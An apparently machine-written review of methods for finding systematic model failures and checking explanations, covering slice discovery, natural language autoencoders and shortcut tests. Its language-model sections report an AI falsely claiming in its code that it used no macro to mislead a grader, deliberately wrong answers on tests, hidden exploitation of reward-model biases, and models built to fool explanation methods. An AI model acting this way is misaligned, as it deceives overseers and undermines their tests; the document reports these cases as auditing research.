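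The benchmark is cleaner than real data because the team replaced every prediction outside the defined groups with the correct answer. It also favours causes that an expert can think of. Descriptions from the language model's general knowledge alone reached a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the images. GH-ESD may therefore be better at testing foreseeable difficulties than at finding surprising ones. Its descriptions come from separate models, so Konforti and colleagues' objection applies to it too. Unlike Domino, GH-ESD checks each description against the detector's errors before reporting it.

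### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how much access the engineer has to the model and its training data.

| Access to the model | Data available | Method to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Labelled photographs | Domino | Checking the captions |
| Outputs only | Hundreds of labelled images per class | Barlow | A robust network for similar images |
| Last-layer activations | Labelled inputs of any kind | Spotlight | Working out what each group has in common |
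| Parameters and gradients | Training data and labelled test inputs | InfEmbed | Approximating the Hessian |
| Freedom to choose the model's design | Images with labelled concepts | CB-SLICE | Labelling concepts and training the model |
| A detector's predictions | Images with labelled objects | GH-ESD | Many calls to an image-text model |

An engineer with a small budget and access to the model's last layer can reasonably run both Spotlight and Domino. Spotlight's searches are quick, and because the two methods use different representations, each may find groups that the other misses. InfEmbed is worth the extra computation when the engineer suspects a problem in the training data. GH-ESD checks every description against every region, so 100 descriptions and 10,000 regions require a million checks with the image-text model. An engineer can reduce this number by testing only descriptions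 that would matter in use.

Some datasets already contain useful descriptions, such as the written reports that often come with medical images. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) presents a way to audit a classifier using reports or other recorded information, without access to the classifier's internals. To test a suspected property, the method compares error rates between images with and without that property within one class, so that a difference between classes isn't mistaken for an effect of the property.

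Most methods receive no information about which errors belong together. A team with money for labelling may do better to spend some of it on collecting that information. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) explores having a program select examples for people to label as belonging or not belonging to a particular failing group. This could suit a team that has already noticed a few related errors and wants to find the rest.

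## Tracing odd behaviour in language models

Most of the methods described so far need a right answer for every input, so that a program can sort the model's decisions into correct and incorrect ones. Inputs to language models rarely come with one, because users can type anything and a request for a poem or advice has many good replies. Someone therefore has to notice or provoke a bad reply before an engineer can look for its cause.

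OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three ways of finding such replies. Researchers run fixed sets of tasks that test for known failures, watch how the model behaves in training and in use, and have AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods can't cover every situation the model might encounter. The tests can also mislead, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the test respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so a test can make a model look worse than it is.

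### Turning activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that describes a language model's activations in English. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one token's activation at one layer and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error of this round trip:

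$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. If $h$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $R(z)$ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. To judge whether that is good, the team compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

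$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2\right]}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.32, a loss of 0.08 means that the descriptions explain 75% of the variance.

The reconstructor learns from examples, with the true activation as the right answer. The verbalizer has no correct descriptions to learn from, so the team trains it by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions.

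The loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The team therefore had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize ordinary text, and trained both parts on those summaries first. To check the finished NLAs for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's meaning rather than its exact wording.

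### English questions and Russian answers

Versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saved early in training sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Evaluators who score only the content of replies could easily miss this, because an answer in Russian may still be sound.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on a transcript in which a model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker whose first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, which seemed the obvious trigger, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions of tokens before that word. When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

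They then examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and used a program to count the languages named in the descriptions. In each transcript, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer well before the model started writing in it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The NLA was therefore not just naming foreign languages at random. But all five transcripts ended in a switch, so the count doesn't measure how often such descriptions also appear before a normal answer in English.

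Because the model picked a language so early and on so little evidence, the team suspected a fault in its training data. If some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer in the original language, the model could predict the answer's language only from faint traces of that language in the translated prompt. It would then learn to detect such traces in every English prompt. The team later found mismatched pairs of this kind in the training data.

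This is good evidence, because the NLA led to a specific prediction that the researchers could check independently. Retraining without the faulty pairs would show whether they were the whole cause. The diagnosis also affects the repair, since an engineer who knew only about the switching might have added more English answers to English prompts and left the faulty pairs in place.

A second case involved a reply that looked like deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the team concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but not planned to deceive. The descriptions also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using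 the tool. The team confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer. The features for the model's own result contributed more than those for the tool's.

### Searching more than one transcript

Descriptions in plain English are easy to group, since a program can search them for a word or cluster them by meaning. But an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Engineers have to choose which tokens to examine, and they can miss the important ones. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that the model had recognised it was being tested in the descriptions of 50 random tokens from each reply. They found fewer signs than the model had openly written down, because its remarks about being tested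 filled only a small part of replies that were thousands of tokens long.

Sparse autoencoder features need less computation. The program in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) links prompts with similar features, splits the resulting graph into groups, and finds the features that are unusually active in each group. A language model then proposes a description of each feature and tests it on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. On the program's own measures, a revised description scored higher than the first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model. The groups in these experiments were languages and topics such as coding, so it is not yet known whether the program can separate failures by cause.

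If the odd behaviour appeared after a particular stage of training, an engineer can compare the model before and after that stage. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to conceal a secret word. Describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's revealed the word for most of the models.

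### Can an auditor find a hidden cause?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how much NLAs help when the researchers know the cause but the investigator doesn't. The investigator, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on made-up documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's replies during training. One was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the Haiku model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

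The agent could question the target and examine its internals. To win, it had to show that the target had learned that its habits exploited documented biases of reward models, not just notice a habit such as putting chocolate in every recipe.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of audits. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found a description of the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

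The improvement is large, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They mainly helped agents trace a habit they had already provoked to its cause. When the agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the made-up documents, a query such as "reward model" found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave no benefit.

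The result also depended on the layer. The successful NLA used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same target had located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have no such research to guide this choice and would probably need to try several layers.

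### Invented details and missing information

NLA descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and that statements which recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The "Russian" finding concerns a general theme and recurred across neighbouring tokens, so it is more likely to be true. Engineers can check a quotation against the transcript, but they can't check a statement about the model's reasoning this way.

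The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's NLAs trained. But *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that invented details increased with standard training in three families of open models. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of on a single reconstruction. It kept the gains in useful information and slowed the growth of invented details.

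Anthropic's NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, and the unexplained part could include whatever caused a particular failure. The percentage is also a poor measure of how useful an NLA is. Of the three NLAs compared, the one for Opus 4.6 explained the least variance but did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions contained known information.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the training goal because a false description can still contain enough information to identify the activation and produce a good reconstruction. For example, naming the Korean chronicle points the reconstructor towards Korean history, even though the passage didn't mention the chronicle. Consistent with this objection, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but related statements harmed the reconstructions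 more than deleting unrelated ones, so training may reward some false statements. However, deleting true statements did more harm than deleting false ones, so training also favours accuracy to some extent.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses similar evidence from Chalnev, who independently developed a closely related tool. The tool's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on activations, were better at sorting the same activations into categories, so an engineer who already knows what to look for may do better with a probe.

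One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Opus 4.6 would normally complete the rhyme with "rabbit", and the descriptions at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and altered the model's activation to match:

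$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\lVert R(z') - R(z) \rVert}$$

Here $z'$ is the edited description and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. This technique, called steering, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other completions were muddled. The description therefore captured something that affects the rhyme, but the failures make it unclear how much of the plan it captured. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely.

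### Grouping failures in written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading this trace requires no extra computation or access to the model's internals. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) uses such traces to group failures on problems in mathematics, logic and code, which have right answers.

A language model first sorts problems into small groups by structure. For each wrong answer, it compares the trace with a reference solution, finds the step where they diverge, and describes the apparent failure, such as overlooking a constraint. It then merges similar descriptions. Yang selected five failure modes for each group. To test each one, Yang added the condition behind it to problems the model had solved and removed it from problems the model had failed.

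Yang scores the failure modes with Shapley values, treating each mode as a player. Five modes have 32 possible combinations, few enough to calculate the values exactly. In one group of maths problems, calculating areas had a value of 0.37, meaning it changed the share of correct answers by 37 percentage points on average. Overlooking constraints scored 0.25 in a group of logic problems. For code with loops, the largest cause was updating a variable when the program shouldn't have (0.27).

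To check stability, Yang repeated the analysis on samples of 5 to 40 problems. The overlap between lists of failure modes averaged at least 0.59, where 1 means identical lists. The order of importance was much less stable, with a rank correlation of only 0.33 to 0.44 even with 40 problems, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An engineer could use the list to decide what to investigate, but shouldn't rely on it to decide what to fix first. Some failure modes also have names too broad to suggest a repair. "Application of formulas", for instance, could cover dozens of different mistakes.

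The method assumes that the trace contains the step that went wrong. Yang tests part of this assumption by giving the steps to a separate program that can't see the original problem. The steps aren't allowed to include the answer or any intermediate results. On two sets of maths problems, the program failed to reproduce 6.4% or less of the model's correct answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts from different sources, it failed on 58% to 70%. The failure rate also varied with the instructions given to the model. On a set of mixed reasoning problems, it was 4.2% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 54.3% when the model had to write a plan first.

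Yang treats these failures as a sign that the reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. For HotpotQA, Yang also gives a simpler explanation, which is that the steps leave out facts the program needs. The good results in mathematics show that the written steps are enough to reach the answer, but the model could have reached it another way. Šekrst and Geld make the same distinction for NLAs.

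### Do stated reasons match the computation?

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows a mismatch without relying on an NLA. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to the model's background instructions that assigned a reward to even numbers, it almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. Only that line had changed, so it must have affected the answer.

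The NLA descriptions did mention the reward. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and steered the model with the difference, odd numbers became much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

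Unstated reasoning also turns up in more realistic settings. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic told it to complete a task without macros (stored sequences of commands). The model used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. According to the NLA descriptions, the line was meant to mislead a grader, but the model's written output never mentioned this. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8, where the descriptions referred to a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

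Models may also recognise that they are being tested without saying so. Anthropic found signs of this in the NLA descriptions for 26% of problems in a popular programming test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly check what the model had recognised. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed level in every test, as they should if the measure is sound.

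A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found mismatches in the other direction, where the trace revealed something the answer hid. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a case in which a model listed ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. Covert misbehaviour became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being in a test from the traces, and less common when they added such remarks. So even incomplete written reasoning can affect what a model does. An engineer can test a reason given in the trace as a possible cause, but shouldn't rule out other causes because the trace doesn't mention them.

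Reasoning traces may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities in the year before Lindsey's update of December 2026. The team had mainly sought a complete account of how neural networks work. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

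Much of the new work at Anthropic traces unwanted behaviour to its causes. Recent investigations have covered attacks on real computer systems and attempts to conceal forbidden actions. Lindsey thinks the concern about written reasoning also makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too computationally demanding for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers tried to confirm what NLA descriptions suggested with independent methods before fully trusting them.

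## Checking that a finding is real

Suppose an engineer concludes from a search that a detector misses pedestrians at dusk because of their dark clothing. This could be wrong in several ways. The detector may do no worse on these pedestrians than on others, and the apparent difference may be due to chance. The explanation that pointed to the clothing may not reflect how the detector works. Or the real cause may be something that often occurs with dark clothing in these pictures, such as low light. These errors need different tests, and a finding can pass one test but fail another.

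### Does the group really fail more often?

Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% and the search produces groups of 40 images. If a group is no harder than the rest of the data, it will have four errors on average, and the probability of 10 or more is

$$P(X \ge 10) = \sum_{k=10}^{40} \binom{40}{k}\, 0.1^k\, 0.9^{40-k} \approx 0.005$$

Ten errors in 40 images is an error rate of 25%, and an engineer who had chosen this group in advance would be right to take it seriously. But if the engineer searches 1,000 such groups, about five will have 10 or more errors by chance. Overlap between the groups doesn't change that average, but it makes false findings more likely to occur together.

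A thousand groups is realistic, since HiBug2 proposed more than 3,000 in the comparison with GH-ESD. Methods such as Domino and Spotlight may produce more false findings than the calculation suggests, because they use the model's errors to decide which images belong to a group.

To weed out false findings, the engineer tests each promising group on images that weren't used in the search. The engineer writes down what the group has in common, collects 40 new images that fit the description, and counts the errors. A group passes if it has eight or more. An ordinary group has a 4% chance of passing, so on average 0.2 of the five false findings would pass. A group with a true error rate of 30% would pass 94% of the time. The threshold can be lower than in the search because the engineer is testing a handful of groups instead of a thousand.

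The new count is also a better estimate of the error rate. A search tends to pick groups whose error rates were high partly by chance, so the original rates are too high on average. Ideally, someone who can't see the model's answers should decide which new images fit the description. Someone who can see them may be tempted to leave out images the model got right.

Finding images that fit a description can be harder than counting the model's errors on them. Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions that students had written for groups of images. They used CLIP to rank images by similarity to each description, then checked the top-ranked ones by hand and kept up to 40 that fitted. For 44 of the 180 descriptions, they found fewer than 15. They appear to have drawn these images from the same collection that the tools had searched, so some of the original errors may have been counted twice. Fifteen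 images is also a very small sample. If the model's average accuracy is 70%, a group of 15 that is no harder than average has a 5% chance of scoring more than 20 points below that.

Some of the fresh data should come from a different source, because new images from the same source usually contain the same shortcuts. Delzer and Bender mention a pneumonia detector that relied on marks showing which hospital an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. Testing the detector on more X-rays from the same hospitals would have made it look reliable.

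If no new data are available, the engineer can set part of the pool aside before the search begins. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this when looking for shortcuts in text classifiers. It tests whether a pattern of words goes with a particular label in one part of the data, then repeats the test on the other part. It also controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those it reports. An engineer can apply the same idea to failing groups. Out of 1,000 ordinary groups, about one will by chance have an error count so high that its probability is below 0.001. If a search of 1,000 groups finds 20 with counts that extreme, about one of the 20 is probably a false finding, which is acceptable for a list of leads.

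### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

Researchers can test whether explanations describe a model correctly if they already know what the model relies on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained such models on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. They altered the training images of one class, such as the hands of children before puberty, by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

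They then confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut. They took images the model had put in other classes, added the tag, stripes or blur, and counted how many moved to the altered class. A model counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% moved, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved for any of the three alterations.

The team tested heatmaps, concept activation vectors and training-data influence. The heatmaps came from the plain gradient and three other methods. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds up gradients as the image fades in from black, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it works backwards through the network.

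The team compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. These are the scores for the hospital tag on the hand X-rays.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
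| Clean model on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Shortcut model and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The top row shows that heatmaps highlight the tag if the engineer knows to look at tagged images. But they highlight it only somewhat less when the model doesn't use it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the clean model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71). A bright tag on a heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag.

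The bottom row covers an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag and has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps wouldn't alert this engineer to a problem. That seems right for guided backpropagation, because the two models' heatmaps look much the same. For the other methods, the heatmaps are only weakly similar, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much the heatmaps of two clean models differ. For blur, all four methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

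Concept vectors detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them by name, and they raised no false alarms on clean models. They missed the blur even when the team tested for it. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints and the wrist, the shortcut models looked no different from the clean ones.

Training-data influence worked for all three shortcuts, but only if the engineer chose a test image that contained the shortcut. The most influential training images then tended to contain it too. All those images also belong to the predicted class, so someone who checks only their labels may think the model is sound.

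The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's answers, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend it for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
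|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the shortcut model, although each one lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change. The training images lowered the clean model's rating just as much, which suggests that they made people more cautious in general. Only people who had both a warning and concept explanations tended to reject the shortcut model.

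### A more favourable result

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more positive conclusion by replacing the human with a trained classifier. For each planted shortcut (a small square, a stripe or noise), they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and had it predict, from a single explanation, whether a model it hadn't seen relied on the shortcut. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means the explanations contain no usable information.

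| Images | Shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | Square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| Flat shapes | Stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| Flat shapes | Noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3D shapes | Square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3D shapes | Stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3D shapes | Noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

All the scores are above 50%. On the 3D shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate with heatmaps even for images that had no shortcut and came from an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have helped a person notice the model was faulty.

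The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations contain traces of a shortcut, while the experiment with 200 people shows that people often can't use them. The classifier was also trained on explanations from 70 models with the same shortcut, each labelled as faulty, whereas an engineer usually has one model and no such examples. Cardozo and colleagues don't report whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a model that relies on noise. The simple artificial shapes may also have made the task easier.

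Cardozo and colleagues have a good argument against the similarity scores. They made heatmaps from pure noise, and these scored 0.965 on the measure in the top row of the earlier table, where a perfect heatmap scores 1. Their own classifier scored 51.2% on the same noise, close to guessing. This weakens the part of the case against heatmaps that rests on similarity scores, but it doesn't affect the results with people.

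Grouping may also succeed where single explanations fail. InfEmbed, for example, found the age group whose training X-rays had been altered. It had an advantage, though, because the test images lacked the shortcut, so the model made errors on them.

### Comparing the model with a random one

Engineers can catch a bad explanation method with a test that takes little compute. They replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmaps again. If the heatmaps hardly change, they don't reflect what the model learned. Researchers introduced this check in 2018, along with a second one in which they train a model on shuffled labels. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, the shuffled-label check could work for any kind of explanation, although researchers have reported it only for methods that score input features.

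The best-known failure is guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely depend on the trained weights. It may highlight whatever stands out in the image, which could explain why, on the X-rays, it was the best at highlighting a tag that the model used but also the worst for false alarms.

Adebayo and colleagues note that methods which keep only positive contributions generally have this weakness. HUDD uses such a rule to produce its heatmaps, so anyone who uses HUDD should run the check. New methods can fail it too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, by randomising the last three layers of an image classifier. The heatmaps before and after had a rank correlation of about 1.00, so the ranking of pixels by relevance hardly changed.

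The result of this check can depend on the model as well as the method. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) examined weather and climate models, using the similarity between explanations from two different random networks as a baseline. Explanations from the trained model resembled those from a random network less than the random ones resembled each other. Integrated Gradients did fairly well, although earlier studies had rated it poorly on this kind of check. Running the check on the model in question is therefore better than relying on a published ranking.

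Checking an explanation needn't take long. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) used just 32 images for two separate tests, one that randomised ten layers of each network and one that shuffled the images' pixels. Shuffling should also change the explanation, since it destroys the picture's content.

An engineer can apply the same idea to the whole search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes checking any finding about a trained network by running the same analysis on a random network and comparing the results. For probes trained on a model's activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. If clustering a random network's heatmaps produces the same groups as clustering the trained network's, those groups probably reflect how the images look rather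 than what the model learned.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass these checks and still be useless for finding faults. A stricter test checks whether the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest drive the model's answer. The engineer starts with a blurred image, restores the most important patches first, and records the model's score after each step. Suppose four patches are restored in the order given by one heatmap, and the score for "horse" goes from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. With another heatmap's order, it goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The average height of the score curve is 0.73 for the first heatmap and 0.45 for the second, so the first is the better guide to what the model uses. However, a half-blurred picture may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's score for it may not mean much.

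### Disagreement and deception

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same model. On the untagged hand X-rays, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for the shortcut model and the clean one, while the other three methods did not. Which method is most informative also depends on the data. Cardozo and colleagues found that influential training images contained more information than heatmaps for flat shapes, but less for 3D shapes.

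Agreement between explanation methods is reassuring only if the methods work in different ways. Adebayo and colleagues compared their ranking of influential training images with two alternatives and found rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.76. That suggests the ranking didn't depend much on the formula, but all three methods could share a flaw. A heatmap and a counterfactual that point to the same watermark are more convincing. When methods disagree, the engineer should treat each explanation as a separate guess and test it by changing the input. The engineer should test plain-English explanations the same way, because they often contain invented details.

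Someone who wants to hide a fault can also design a model to produce explanations that don't reveal it. Adebayo and colleagues cite several papers from 2019 and 2020 on manipulating explanations. Some explanation methods, including common ways of estimating Shapley values, feed the model artificially altered inputs. A model can be trained to recognise these inputs and give unbiased outputs for them while staying biased on real ones. Cardozo and colleagues cite a 2020 study of models that conceal unfairness from several explanation methods at once.

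This is mainly a concern when an engineer has to judge a model from a supplier who has something to hide. Checking the error rate on fresh, real data is the best protection, because the model can only do well on that test by handling those inputs well.

### Is the named cause the actual one?

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and see what the model does. An engineer can remove the feature from inputs that have it, add it to inputs that don't, or swap it for an alternative, such as one hospital's tag for another's. The average effect on the probability of class $y$ is

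$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\,p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j)\,\bigr]$$

where $x_j$ is an original input and $x'_j$ is the edited version. If painting over the source tag lowers the average probability of "horse" from 0.90 to 0.50, then $\Delta$ is −0.40. Some of this may come from the painting itself. If painting over an equally large patch of grass lowers the probability to 0.85, the tag accounts for about 0.35.

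Removing a feature may have little effect even if the model uses it, because a model that has learned two shortcuts may give the same answer when only one is missing. Adding the feature to other images can reveal that the model uses it, as when Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari.

*UNMASK* shows why these tests are needed even when the statistics look conclusive. Ravuru and Srivastava studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used a larger language model to generate patterns that might serve as shortcuts, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. Ten patterns passed the statistical tests, including a large overlap in words (associated with "follows") and a negative word in the second sentence (associated with "contradicts").

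GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove each pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and another model checked that the meaning still supported the same label. A pattern counted as a real shortcut if removing it significantly lowered the probability of the associated label.

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on only six, although both had learned from the same data. So a shortcut found in one model may not exist in another. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high as without this pattern (an odds ratio of 10). Neither model used the pattern, so an engineer who relied on the correlation alone would have tried to fix a fault that neither model had.

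Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the test on film reviews, where they expected it to find no shortcuts. Words that express an opinion correlate with the label in these reviews because the task is about opinion. The program tested 13 such patterns across two collections and correctly reported none as a shortcut, though with only one model and one training run. This control checks that the test doesn't simply flag every suspicious feature, which would make it useless. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, also evaluate their search on sound collections with and without misleading correlations.

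Edits can change more than the pattern being tested. When Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the rewritten examples, six no longer had the right label. A rewrite that removes "never" may also change the sentence's length or tone. If several patterns occurred together, the program usually removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each contributes. With images, a clumsy edit can leave a smudge that affects the model's output.

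A feature may affect the model's answers without causing the errors in a failing group. To check, the engineer should change that feature in the misclassified images and count how many the model now gets right. For example, to test Barlow's finding about purses, they could add a buckle to the purses that the classifier missed. If most are still misclassified, the missing buckle is probably not the cause, and the engineer should look for something else those purses share.

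### How well do people find faults with these tools?

Most of these methods end with a person interpreting explanations. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine-learning practitioners do this for an hour each. The participants examined a classifier for ten bird species with a program that offered heatmaps, lists of the features associated with each species, and image search by feature. The researchers had planted several faults. For example, every training picture of a Gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training picture did.

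Two-thirds of the participants found faults. They found 3.5 on average, and the best found seven. Participants had help with some of these, because the researchers let them explore freely at first and later discussed four specific failures with them. The study also had no control group, so it can't show how many faults people would have found without explanations.

Participants generally didn't think to look for correct predictions made for the wrong reasons unless the researchers prompted them. They started from the table of errors and often forgot that a class with high accuracy could still depend on a shortcut. Some assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted on a correct answer must be sound evidence. Others formed a theory from a few images and never tested it. One decided that the model was generally biased towards colour and then saw confirmation in species after species.

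Participants who found at most one fault tended to be new to computer vision and didn't know where to start. But three experienced participants also found at most one, partly because they didn't think examining a model's features was the right way to look for faults.

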